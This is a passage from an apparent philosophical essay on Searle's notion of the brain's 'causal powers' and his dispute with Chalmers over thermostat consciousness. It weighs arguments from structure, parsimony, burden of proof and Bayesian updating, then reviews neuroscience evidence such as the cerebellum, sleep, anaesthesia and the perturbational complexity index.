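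Solubility is a similar case. At room temperature, 100 grams of water will dissolve about 36 grams of table salt and about 200 grams of sugar. Chemists could measure and use such figures before anyone knew what happens to the particles of salt when it dissolves, so the word "soluble" was useful even while the power it named was unexplained.

Searle could say that "causal powers" is a name of this sort, a placeholder for an explanation that scientists should look for in the workings of the brain. In his exchange with Chalmers, he sketches this research. Anaesthetics and blows to the head make people unconscious by interfering with certain processes, and patients regain consciousness when some of those processes start again. Searle expects the first answers to involve synapses, peptides, ion channels and neuronal maps. Later, he writes, "we might discover more general principles" that allow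 us to abstract away from the biology.

This seems a sensible way to study consciousness in people. Like Sertürner's research, it works because the researcher can tell when the effect has occurred. A researcher can see whether a dog has fallen asleep, and a patient who comes round from an anaesthetic can usually say so. Somebody who doubted that chalk could cause sleep could test this by feeding some to a dog. We have no such test for thermostats, because nobody knows what would count as a positive result. We cannot compare thermostats that have experience with thermostats that lack it, as we can compare a waking person with an anaesthetised one.

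Scientists can extend the research to thermostats only through the general principles that Searle expects to come later. If they found out what matters about synapses and ion channels, and could describe it without mentioning either, they could check whether a thermostat has it. Perhaps it doesn't. But on Searle's own account, the research would reach thermostats only near its end, and he dismisses them at the start.

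The history of sleeping drugs also shows the risk of relying on the mechanism too soon. Barbiturates make people sleep too, but they differ chemically from morphine and act mainly on different receptors. Someone who knew only about opium and identified the dormitive virtue with opium's chemistry would have wrongly concluded that barbiturates could not work.

### The commentaries of 1980

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's 1980 article with more than two dozen commentaries and his response. Most commentators defended artificial intelligence against the Chinese room argument, but several asked what the causal powers were supposed to be. They were mainly discussing intentionality and understanding, but the difficulty of specifying these powers is the same for consciousness.

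The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn noticed that Searle allows two systems to have the same functional organisation but different causal powers. The powers must therefore depend on some finer detail of the system, and Pylyshyn asked whether it was cell assemblies, individual neurons, protoplasm, protein molecules, atoms of carbon and hydrogen, or elementary particles. "Let Searle name the level," he wrote, arguing that engineers could then simulate it with the wrong kind of stuff.

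Searle answered that Pylyshyn had misstated the argument. Searle said he had never claimed to prove that integrated circuits could not have intentionality, which he considered an empirical question. He claimed only that the circuits would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, and that running a program would not be enough to ensure this. The correction is fair, but Searle did not say at what level the relevant powers are found, and until someone does, an engineer cannot know what to build to duplicate them. If they lie in the signals that neurons send one another, a great many materials could have them. If they lie in the behaviour of particular proteins, very few could, and if they lie in the elementary particles, only a brain could.

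Pylyshyn also objected to a comparison in Searle's article between intentionality and lactation. Searle had argued that nobody is surprised that only systems with certain causal powers can produce milk, so nobody should be surprised that the same is true of minds. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a known chemical make-up. He asked whether Searle thought the brain also secretes intentionality, so that one might test for it by titrating brain tissue. Searle said he did not think intentionality was a fluid. The joke has a serious side, because a chemist can identify milk without knowing where it came from, and can therefore test whether a new device makes it.

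The philosopher Richard Rorty compared Searle to a Catholic defending transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Eucharist become the body and blood of Christ. An Anglican service may look just the same and mean as much to the people who attend it, but the orthodox Catholic will still say that it lacks the special causal powers. Rorty asked how a neutral party could judge such a dispute, and supposed that they would have to wait until we discover more about God. In Searle's case, they would have to wait until we know enough about the brain to distinguish real intentionality from an imitation. Rorty suspected that the wait would never end, because whenever somebody proposed a new model of the brain, Searle could say that it captured only a formal pattern and that the real powers lay elsewhere.

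Searle replied that any valid argument has the same form as some argument with false premises. The argument that Socrates is a dog, that all dogs have three heads, and that Socrates therefore has three heads has the same form as the usual argument that Socrates is mortal, but does not undermine it. For his comparison to work, Rorty would have to show that Searle's premises are as doubtful as the Catholic's. Searle's premises, none of which Rorty had denied, are that people have mental states, that they have brains, and that their brains produce their mental states.

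Searle is right about this, and his position is much better than the Catholic's. We have plenty of evidence that brains affect minds, such as the effects of a drink or a concussion. But Rorty's question about the neutral party is a good one even if all of Searle's premises are true, because they establish that brains have the power without helping anyone decide whether anything else, such as a thermostat, has it.

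The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that prevents them from firing. A demon stimulates each neuron just as if the others had fired. Haugeland held that she would still understand Chinese, although none of her neurons has the right causal powers any more. The demon has those powers but understands only English.

Searle objected only to the last part. He wrote that her neurons still have the right powers and that "they just need some help from the demon". If someone has to wake him in the morning by massaging his head, that does not show that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness. He added that, in general, a simulation that works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes, and not just describe them, will reproduce the effects.

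The comparison with waking is not very close. A person who wakes a sleeper starts a process that the brain then continues by itself, whereas the demon has to step in every time a neuron should have fired. If the woman's powers survive this help, it does not seem to matter much how a signal gets from one neuron to the next, as long as it arrives. That brings Searle nearer to his opponents than he would like, because they also think that the pattern of causes and effects matters more than what carries it. He could reply that the neurons still do something essential when the signals reach them, but then he would have to say what it is, and "a low enough level" is no more definite than what Pylyshyn had complained about.

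Martin Ringle, a computer scientist at Vassar College, found two possible meanings in the phrase "causal powers". The first is the direct physical connection between a nervous system and the outside world. Light from a tree affects the eye and then the brain, whereas a programmer can type a description of the tree into a computer that has no contact with trees. Ringle thought that a machine could easily have such a connection. A photocell responds to light as retinal cells do, and Searle had not identified anything the photocell fails to capture.

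In his response, Searle explains that what matters is what goes on inside the brain, since someone hallucinating a tree can have the same visual experience as someone seeing one. An isolated brain kept alive in a vat could also have experiences of trees. So he clearly did not mean that a system needs only causal connections to the outside world. A thermostat would pass that test, because the air in the room bends its strip.

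Ringle's other reading of "causal powers" was the capacity of neurons to produce felt sensations such as pain. He accepted that only living things had been known to have sensations, but denied that this showed anything about what else could have them. He compared the inference to someone in antiquity asserting that only creatures such as birds and insects could fly. Since Searle never says which property of neurons produces sensations, Ringle concluded that Searle's knowledge of the connection between them must come from "some sort of mystical revelation".

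Searle answered that he had never said only protoplasm would do. He held that anything can be formally simulated, and that whether the simulation also duplicates the causal features of the original is an empirical question in each case. As with Pylyshyn, he was right that his critic had overstated his view, but he again did not describe the causal powers.

Ringle's comparison with flight helps both sides. People in antiquity who concluded that no machine could ever fly were wrong. But if they concluded that a boulder would not take off by itself, they were right, and they didn't need a theory of aerodynamics to justify that belief, because they had seen many boulders and would have noticed one flying. Searle's confidence about thermostats resembles their confidence about boulders, except that they could see a boulder stay on the ground, while he cannot observe that a thermostat feels nothing.

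### Where the effects would show

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, took up the matter again two years later in a letter responding to Searle's review of a book Dennett had edited with Douglas Hofstadter. The letter and Searle's reply appeared together as *The Myth of the Computer* (Dennett and Searle, 1982). Dennett began with what he called control powers. A program running on a suitable machine can control an oil refinery or make out payroll cheques, and the control is real, not simulated. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a programmed machine could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain and so direct everything a human body does. Searle still held that the body might have no mind, because the machine might lack some other power.

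Dennett asked where the physical effects of this other power would show up. They could not show up in behaviour, which would be exactly the same, down to what the body said about its own feelings. If they showed up only in the subject's consciousness, he suspected that Searle was treating them as non-physical, which Searle has always denied. If they were physical, outsiders should be able to detect them, at least in principle. Dennett said he did not believe in these "mysterious causal powers".

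Searle held that neuronal processes cause feelings of thirst, and that these feelings are features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron. He found this no more mysterious than the liquidity of water, which is caused by the behaviour of molecules and is a feature of the water as a whole. It is also not absurd for two systems to behave alike when only one of them has a mind, since a steam locomotive and an electric locomotive can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles.

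The locomotive example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that things that behave alike must be alike inside. It helps less with Dennett's question. We can open the two locomotives and see that one has a boiler, but if we opened the two heads and found neurons in one and circuits in the other, we still wouldn't know whether that difference matters to experience. Liquidity is different because we understand how the movement of molecules lets a substance flow. We can therefore often explain why one substance is liquid at a given temperature and another is not, but nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to compare brains and thermostats in this way.

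But if the only relevant powers are powers to control behaviour, as Dennett holds, it is hard to explain why a person who is completely paralysed can still be in pain. Dennett could answer that the person's brain keeps its control powers and has only lost its connection to the muscles. Someone who thinks of pain as an inner feeling probably won't find that answer complete. Searle is reasonable to insist that there is a real question about what produces the feeling, even though he has no way of answering it for systems very different from us.

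### Running a program and having the power

The causal-powers claim was more useful in Searle's original argument, which was against what he called strong artificial intelligence. Defenders of that view held that anything running the right program must have a mind, whatever it is made of. The claim clarifies what they need to show. A program by itself is a set of formal rules and does nothing. Searle wrote in 1980 that its formal properties have no causal power except to produce the next stage of the program when a machine is running it. Dennett uses his refinery example to point out that the machine can have many other powers once it has the right connections. Describing the program does not settle whether one of these is the power to produce a mind.

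Hofstadter suggested that a few trillion water pipes might produce consciousness. Searle did not rule this out, but replied that if it happened, it would have to be because the pipes duplicated the brain's causal powers, and not simply because they were running a program. Someone who identifies the power only by its effect can say this without naming any mechanism.

The distinction does not prove that programs are insufficient. Every machine running a certain program might have the power, because the program ensures the right pattern of causes whatever the machine is made of. Searle needs the Chinese room argument to rule that out, and many of his critics think the argument fails. The causal-powers claim shows only that we can't assume without argument that running a program gives a machine the power.

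It applies to Chalmers as well. He connects functional organisation with experience by a bridging law, not by definition, so he already treats them as two things. His suggestion about thermostats needs a law too. A bimetallic strip has two states that affect a furnace, and whether there is something it is like to be in either of them is a further question. Chalmers accepts that a real answer requires a detailed theory of the laws connecting functional organisation with experience, and he claims only to have started one.

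## Searle's claim about structure and the charge of begging the question

Searle also had a simpler objection, that thermostats have too little structure to be conscious. Chalmers had written that anyone who finds the idea of conscious thermostats crazy needs to explain why. Searle saw this as an attempt to shift the burden of argument, but he answered it. He asked what features we are supposed to look for when we take a thermostat apart, and wrote that the one on his wall "does not have enough structure even to be a remote candidate".

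Searle did not say what he meant by structure. Presumably he meant parts that do different jobs and affect one another in an organised way. By that standard the metal strip in a thermostat has very little structure, since nearly all its atoms only help it bend. He cannot have meant the number of parts, because a one-gram strip contains about 10²² atoms, over a hundred billion times the number of neurons in a human brain.

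Counting only neurons doesn't give a clear threshold either. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, points out that the human gut has about half a billion neurons, as many as the brain of a small mammal, and can keep working when cut off from the brain. It is not clear that the gut feels anything. A garden snail has only about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system, and Schwitzgebel thinks it might well be conscious. So "enough structure" has to mean enough of the right kind, and Searle does not say which kind.

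### The exchange

Chalmers (1997), in *Response to Searle*, objected that this was "precisely the claim at issue" and that Searle had given no argument for it. If we knew what sort of structure consciousness requires, he added, the mind-body problem would be half-solved. He was accusing Searle of begging the question, which means using as a premise the very claim in dispute. Written out in full, Searle's argument is:

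1. A thermostat has very little structure.
2. Nothing with so little structure can be conscious.
3. So a thermostat is not conscious.

The argument is valid, and Chalmers accepts the first premise. He doubts the second, but an argument does not beg the question just because an opponent doubts one of its premises. Chalmers makes a similar point when he defends his own argument against the same charge. He writes that, in a very weak sense, the premises of any argument assume its conclusion, because if the conclusion were false, one of them would have to be false. The charge against Searle has to be that he gives no reason to accept the second premise to anyone who does not already think thermostats are unconscious. That is true of the review, where Searle does not argue for his remark about structure.

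In his exchange with Chalmers, Searle said he was not sure what sort of argument Chalmers expected. He pointed to what we already know about brains and anaesthetics, and said that thermostats have nothing remotely like the processes that cause consciousness in us.

Chalmers replied on his website that these facts support agnosticism about whether thermostats are conscious, not denial. To deny that they are, Searle also had to assume that consciousness requires the specific features of brains, and Chalmers said that to assume this was "again to beg the question".

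Searle also accused Chalmers of begging the question. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same functional organisation must have the same experiences, because otherwise someone's experience could change massively, say when silicon replaced their neurons, without their ever noticing. Searle objected that the person might notice and be unable to show it. He said Chalmers could exclude this only by assuming that conscious noticing always matches outward behaviour, which was the point at issue. Chalmers answered that he had argued against this possibility in his book, and gave the page. Whether or not that argument works, it is the right kind of answer to the charge. Searle could offer only the facts about brains in reply to the charge against him.

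The fact that a certain structure is sufficient for consciousness in brains does not make it necessary everywhere. The evidence from anaesthesia shows that certain processes are necessary in people, because people lose consciousness when those processes stop, but it does not show that they are necessary in other systems. Similarly, if Searle took the spark plugs out of his petrol car, or any other petrol car, the engine would stop. But the diesel engine he imagines putting in its place has no spark plugs, so they are not necessary for engines in general.

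### What the word "thermostat" picks out

Searle also points out that "thermostat" does not name a type of physical object, and this has consequences for both sides. Objects count as thermostats because of their use, as paperweights do, and there is no single density that all paperweights share.

If thermostats have no common physical make-up, "Are thermostats conscious?" may have no single answer. Thermostats would also have no common amount of structure, and a modern programmable one contains a microchip with far more working parts than a metal strip. Searle's claim about structure can therefore apply only to particular devices, such as the one on his wall.

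Searle's point is a weaker objection to Chalmers, whose proposal does not depend on the word. On the unconstrained version of Chalmers's principle, the strip would have experiences because its states make a difference to something else, whatever anyone calls those states. Searle replies that such information exists only relative to an observer. He argues the same way about computation. As Preston explains in a paper on that argument, Searle holds that computation is defined by the assignment of 0s and 1s, and that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1. Searle adds that without observers, everything has some information and some functional organisation, so the notions become empty. Chalmers answers that everything has mass too, but mass is not an empty notion. The sun's strong gravity depends on its particular, very large mass, and an experience could likewise depend on a particular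 organisation.

This is a good answer, but Searle's point causes trouble for Chalmers elsewhere. In a draft of his book, Chalmers writes that he would not quite say that a rock is conscious, even if all information comes with experience. A rock contains many systems that carry information, and none of their experiences would count as the rock's own. He says a thermostat is different because it has a "canonical" set of information states. But those states seem to be canonical because people use the device to control heating. The thermostat's strip also conducts electricity, reflects light and warms the air beside it, and it carries information in all these ways too. If experience is intrinsic, it should not matter which of these effects people care about. Chalmers admits that his usage is loose. The strip may have no better claim than a rock to experiences of its own, though this does not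 show that it feels nothing.

### Generalising from known cases

Searle never set out a full argument that consciousness needs a rich structure, but he could give several. The most obvious is inductive. Everything we know to be conscious has a complex nervous system, and people generalise from known cases all the time.

These cases are a biased sample, because we recognise consciousness in other people by what they tell us and in animals by their resemblance to us. A conscious thing that could not talk and was nothing like us would be left out. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of mistake with a man who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Schwitzgebel argues that the sample is even narrower, since all or nearly all of our introspective and verbal evidence comes from a single species. He thinks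 our conclusions are less secure the further we go from that species.

It is also unclear which features of the known cases to generalise. They have rich structure, but they also contain carbon and water and come from Earth. Searle allows that a silicon brain or a Martian might be conscious, so he doesn't conclude that consciousness requires carbon. He therefore needs a reason to generalise from structure and not from chemistry, and the sample doesn't supply one. Schwitzgebel describes the same problem with snails. If we learned that consciousness in people involves certain features, a snail would probably have something like some of them. We could then argue from the similarities that the snail is conscious, or from the differences that it isn't.

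Searle's best reply is that a biased sample can still be informative. A thermostat has none of the features that scientists connect with consciousness in people, except in the thinnest sense, so we have much less reason to think it conscious than to think a snail is. That seems right, but it doesn't give us a reason to deny that the thermostat is conscious. The induction would give Searle that reason if we had also examined simple systems and found no experience in them, and nobody knows how to do that.

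### Parsimony

Another argument is that we should not believe in more things than we need. We can explain everything a thermostat does by the way metals expand, and supposing it also has experiences would explain nothing further.

Chalmers again answers that the same would be true of brains if we understood them completely, so this would be an equally good reason to deny that people have experience. He gives a similar answer to anyone who says they could build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in. He says that people make new brains by having children, and they don't put the consciousness in separately.

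Searle can reject the comparison. He thinks that consciousness helps to explain what people do, just as the solidity of the pistons helps to explain how an engine runs. He remarks that "you can't write a book if you are unconscious", any more than you can run an engine with a piston made of butter. If he is right, we need experience to explain people but not thermostats. So parsimony is a better argument for Searle than it would be for Chalmers, but only because they already disagree about whether experience helps to explain anything.

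A theory can also be simple in more than one way. Searle's view posits fewer conscious things, but Chalmers thinks that a law with no cut-off is simpler than a law with one. In other sciences, simple laws often matter more than a short list of what exists. Before the 1990s, astronomers had confirmed no planets outside the solar system. A theory on which only the sun had planets would have posited fewer planets, but it would have needed an explanation of why the sun differed from other stars.

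Searle could answer that some properties belong only to organised wholes. A single molecule of water is not liquid, and physics would be no simpler if it were. This is a fair answer if consciousness is a higher-level feature of brains, as he believes. If it is a fundamental property, as Chalmers believes, we should expect to find it in simple things. Parsimony gives an undecided reader no reason to choose between these views. Even where it does apply, it may justify only declining to assert that a thermostat has experiences, not denying that it does.

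### Who has to prove what

Searle and Chalmers each thought the other had the burden of proof. Searle wrote that Chalmers's views were so implausible that "the onus of proof is on him".

Rules about the burden of proof are for deciding what to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question. A court that acquits someone for lack of evidence has not found that they are innocent. Similarly, if Chalmers has the burden and fails to meet it, we should not accept that thermostats are conscious, but it doesn't follow that they are not.

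Sometimes, though, we do go further and disbelieve. Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody can disprove this, but hardly anyone would be agnostic about it, because we know how teapots are made and how things get into space, so we know a teapot is very unlikely to be there. We have no comparable knowledge of how experiences come about. If we did, Searle's claim that we know too much to take conscious thermostats seriously would be a good one.

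The burden of proof also depends on what each of them claims. Chalmers says in his letter only that panpsychism "cannot be ruled out at the start of inquiry". To defend that, he needs to show that the arguments against panpsychism fail, but he doesn't need to prove that anything simple is conscious. Searle calls conscious thermostats "quite out of the question" for anyone who takes biology seriously. This is a strong claim, and Searle needs to support it as much as Chalmers would need to support a claim that thermostats are conscious.

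Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a neutral starting point for assigning the burden of proof. Some leading theorists think that even microscopic particles have experiences, while others have denied that dogs do. We need a good general theory to find out how widespread consciousness is, but to build one we have to assume something about how widespread it is. He concludes that theories of consciousness inevitably beg the question when people apply them to creatures very unlike us.

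If so, Searle's mistake is common and hard to avoid. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* gives the kind of argument he left out. It treats consciousness as an adaptation, which would block the inference that most non-living things, including thermostats, are conscious. This is an improvement because critics can examine the reason. But someone who thinks experience is a fundamental property will not grant that it is an adaptation.

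### Being surer of the conclusion

Searle may not need an argument. G. E. Moore held up his hands and said that he was more certain of having them than of any premise a sceptic could use to show that he might not. Many people are similarly confident that simple things are not conscious. Schwitzgebel says they are more confident that there is nothing it is like to be a proton than they could be in any clever argument to the contrary, and that this is not unreasonable.

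Searle often reasons like this. He compares Chalmers to someone who works out that 2 + 2 = 7 and decides that perhaps it does, instead of looking for the error. He made the same kind of argument in a 2013 exchange with the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, whose theory implies that a photodiode, a simple light sensor, has a tiny amount of consciousness. Searle wrote that this looked like a reductio ad absurdum (a disproof by absurd consequences) of any theory that implied it.

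Searle's logic is valid, since a set of premises that implies something false must include at least one false premise. But Chalmers points out that the premises Searle most wanted to refute do not imply panpsychism. Someone can hold that experience is not physical, and that functional organisation determines it, while denying that everything has it. If panpsychism is absurd, that counts only against the further claim that all information comes with experience, which Chalmers had not committed himself to.

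It is harder to say how much weight the feeling of certainty deserves. Moore could see his hands, but nobody has observed that a thermostat lacks consciousness. When Chalmers remarked that it seems just as implausible for a lump of grey matter to be conscious, Searle answered that "where the brute facts of biology are concerned, arguments about plausibility are irrelevant". He was right about brains, because we know from our own case that they produce consciousness. But if something that implausible turned out to be true, the implausibility of a conscious thermostat is weaker evidence than it seems.

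Schwitzgebel gives a more general reason for caution in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that every large claim about the nature of consciousness is both bizarre, meaning it conflicts strikingly with common sense, and dubious, meaning nothing compels us to prefer it to all its rivals. If every theory is bizarre, common sense must be wrong about consciousness somewhere, though it could still be right about thermostats. Schwitzgebel is still moderately confident that dogs are conscious and protons are not, mostly on "intuitive commonsense grounds".

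Similarly, it seems reasonable for someone who is already sure that thermostats feel nothing to reject a speculative argument that they do. But this doesn't help anyone who is unsure, and someone who is sure that thermostats feel something could equally reject arguments that they don't.

### An example with numbers

Probability makes it easier to see what the evidence about brains can show. The figures below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that either consciousness requires a rich structure or a simple structure can be enough, and that someone starts out 90 per cent confident that it requires a rich one. They then learn that patients given anaesthetics stop responding and usually report afterwards that they felt nothing.

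By Bayes' theorem, the new probability that rich structure is necessary is

0.90 × *a* ÷ (0.90 × *a* + 0.10 × *b*)

where *a* is the probability of this evidence if rich structure is necessary, and *b* is its probability if simple structure can be enough. If both are 0.8, the result is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.90. The evidence has changed nothing. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is only 0.4, the result is 0.72 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.947.

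There is a case for the lower value of *b*. An anaesthetised brain still has billions of living neurons and is far more complex than a thermostat. If a metal strip has enough structure for experience, it would be surprising if this brain did not. So anyone who thinks simple structure is enough might expect the patient to keep feeling something, and the patient's report of feeling nothing would count against that view.

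Chalmers's book contains a reply to this, although he was writing about unconscious processes in a waking brain. If all information comes with experience, he says, then the information in those processes does too, but that experience is not mine. A single neuron might have some faint experience, as a thermostat might, and I would know nothing about it. Similarly, parts of an anaesthetised brain could have experiences that do not belong to the patient. The patient can report only their own experiences, so their reports on waking would be the same as those patients actually give. If the patient did feel something very simple under the anaesthetic, they might not remember it.

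So *a* and *b* should be equal, or nearly so, and the figure should stay at about 0.90. The evidence does not count against Chalmers's view because the view allows for experiences that nobody could report. For the same reason, different evidence would not have supported it, so someone who began with a low opinion of it can keep that opinion.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.50 and thinks the evidence favours rich structure by two to one will end at about 0.67. To reach 0.90, they would need evidence nine times as likely if rich structure were necessary as if it were not, and the effects of anaesthetics are much weaker evidence than that.

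*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applies Bayesian reasoning to an actual simple machine, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed rules to turn people's remarks into questions. It starts with a probability of one in six that ELIZA was conscious and updates it under several theoretical stances on consciousness. Every stance lowered the probability, and the highest result was 0.03. For the probability to fall that far, the evidence must be about six and a half times as likely if ELIZA was not conscious as if it was. The evidence can be this strong because each stance already specifies which features indicate consciousness. A stance on which any information processing was enough would have raised the probability. The calculation is useful to someone who accepts one of the model's stances, but it can't settle which structures matter, because that has to come from the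 stances.

Someone who stays at 0.90 should give a conscious thermostat a probability of no more than one in ten. It should probably be well below that, because even if some simple structure is enough for experience, a thermostat might have the wrong one. Most people would call this disbelief, and it is reasonable without a proof. Searle is entitled to disbelieve that thermostats are conscious, but not to say that it is out of the question, because neither his remark about structure nor anything he says about brains brings the probability close to zero for someone who did not start there. Chalmers is right that Searle has not ruled out conscious thermostats, but Chalmers has not shown that everyone ought to be agnostic about them.

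## What the brain shows about the structures that matter

When Searle defended his claim about structure, he mentioned anaesthetics and blows to the head but gave few details. Neuroscientists now know much more about which parts and states of the brain are associated with experience, and any repair of his argument should start with that evidence. The most useful comparisons are between different groups of living neurons, or between the same neurons at different times. We may learn from them what kind of structure matters, because the mere presence of neurons cannot explain the differences in experience.

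### The cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain, below the cerebral cortex, and helps to coordinate movement. It has over 50 billion neurons (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024, *Small but Mighty*), more than half the brain's total and more than twice as many as the cortex. These figures are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the familiar total of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain to a study of just four brains, and calculated that the existing data allow an average between 61 and 99 billion. But the argument needs only a cerebellum with tens of billions of neurons, which it has on any of these estimates.

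A few people are born without a cerebellum. Doctors led by Feng Yu described one of them, a 24-year-old woman, in a case report quoted in ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*. She could not stand unaided until she was four, speak intelligibly until she was six, or walk unaided until she was seven. But she did learn to walk and talk, and there is no reason to doubt that she was conscious.

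Fiez and Stoodley report that every well-studied case of a person born without a cerebellum involved problems with both movement and thinking. They reject as a myth the claim in some popular accounts that these people are unimpaired. The cases are also rare, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that people with the condition usually have small remnants of cerebellar tissue.

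A person can lack a cerebellum, and with it tens of billions of neurons, and still have experiences. This is weak evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to experience, because people can also be conscious with only one hemisphere of the cortex, and nobody concludes that the hemispheres have nothing to do with experience. The effects of injury are better evidence. An adult with an injured cerebellum moves and speaks clumsily, whereas an injury to the visual cortex can leave someone blind.

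Some findings suggest a larger role for the cerebellum. In *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness*, the amount of information about a stimulus in the cerebellum varied with how deeply people were sedated, though in a complicated way. In *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state*, activating Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, helped anaesthetised animals recover, and inhibiting the cells delayed recovery. The cerebellum can therefore affect whether the rest of the brain supports experience, but this doesn't show that the cerebellum supports experience itself.

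The cortex and the cerebellum are also wired differently. Neurons in the cortex excite one another in loops, so their activity can continue after the stimulus has gone. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* points out that feedback in cerebellar circuits is only inhibitory and cannot sustain activity in this way, and proposes that this is why we are not aware of what the cerebellum does. Even if that explanation is wrong, the comparison suggests that consciousness depends on how neurons affect one another, not on how many there are. This would give Searle's phrase "enough structure" a more definite meaning than he gave it.

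### Sleep and anaesthesia

The cortex has the same neurons in deep sleep as in wakefulness, and they still fire. About once a second, they fall silent together and then resume firing. This produces large slow waves in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The anaesthetics propofol and xenon cause a similar state.

People who wake from this kind of sleep often, but not always, say they were experiencing nothing. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. In one study, people described a dream 45 per cent of the time, a vague dream without content 33 per cent, and no experience 22 per cent. In another, the figures were 34, 39 and 28 per cent.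 In the deepest stage, people reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time.

This variation lets researchers compare awakenings from the same kind of sleep. When people reported no dream, their slow brain activity had been stronger and their fast activity weaker. Since they were asleep in both cases, sleep alone cannot explain the difference. Memory might explain it, because someone who dreamt and forgot would also report nothing.

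Ketamine, like propofol, can make people unresponsive, but *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* notes that they may still have experiences. We know this because some describe vivid dreams afterwards. A theory of which structures matter for consciousness should therefore group ketamine with waking and dreaming rather than with propofol.

### Pulsing the brain and compressing the response

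The perturbational complexity index measures how parts of the cortex affect one another. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The researchers hold a coil against the patient's head, and a brief magnetic pulse activates neurons in a small area of cortex. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers repeat the pulse about every two seconds and use a scan of the patient's head to estimate where in the cortex the activity occurred.

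They keep only the activity that is a statistically significant response to the pulse. They record it in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse. An entry is 1 if that place was active at that moment and 0 otherwise.

Next they compress the table with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the software that makes zip files. The algorithm looks for patterns that have already occurred, so a repetitive table compresses well and a varied one does not. The index is

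PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) ÷ (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries, and *H* is the entropy of the table, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), with *p* the proportion of 1s. Dividing by *H* corrects for the fact that any table with very few 1s compresses well. In a made-up table of 1,000 entries, half of them 1s, *H* is 1 and log₂ *L* is about 10. A response with 20 distinct patterns would then score about 0.2, and one with 50 would score about 0.5. A table as disorderly as a series of coin tosses would score about 1.

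When someone is awake, the activity spreads to distant areas and continues for about 300 milliseconds, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*. In non-REM sleep, the first response is larger, but it stays near the coil and soon dies away, so the score is low. The score would also be low if the activity spread everywhere but every area responded in the same way, so a high score requires areas to affect one another without all behaving alike.

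The index's developers chose a cut-off of 0.31 by testing people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. This cut-off perfectly separated waking, dreaming and ketamine from non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. Because the developers had chosen it to fit these people, applying it to others was a better test.

They did this with 81 patients who had severe brain injuries. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who sometimes respond purposefully but cannot communicate, 36 scored above the cut-off. When Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow, with analysts who did not know the diagnoses, 11 of 12 such patients scored above it, making 47 of 50 across the two studies. A newer version of the test, which needs fewer electrodes,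 detected about 92 per cent of minimally conscious patients.

The results are harder to interpret for patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no purposeful behaviour. Of 43 in the first study, 9 scored above the cut-off, 21 gave a simple response and 13 gave no measurable response. In Moscow, 4 of 11 scored above the cut-off. Either the index is wrong about the high scorers, or they are conscious and cannot show it. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month results for three of the four high scorers in Moscow. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri, 2026) describes a patient in whom the method detected signs of consciousness that other advanced tests had missed. But there is no independent way to check such a result while the patient remains unresponsive.

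Low scores may have the same cause in injured patients as in sleepers. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, found that neurons in unresponsive patients stop firing soon after the pulse, which interrupts its effects. The neurons may be alive and active but unable to sustain complex interactions.

Koch and Tononi's integrated information theory inspired the index, which can be useful even if the theory is wrong. *Integrated information theory* (2026) acknowledges that the results do not strongly test the theory's distinctive claims and arguably fit rival theories too.

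### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by completely disconnecting a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child can still talk and feel using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex controls no muscles and receives no sensory input, except smell in some cases. If the isolated cortex had experiences, the child could not report them.

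Earlier brain scans had shown that the isolated hemisphere keeps many of its usual patterns of activity. Some researchers took this as a sign that the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", with dreamlike experiences.

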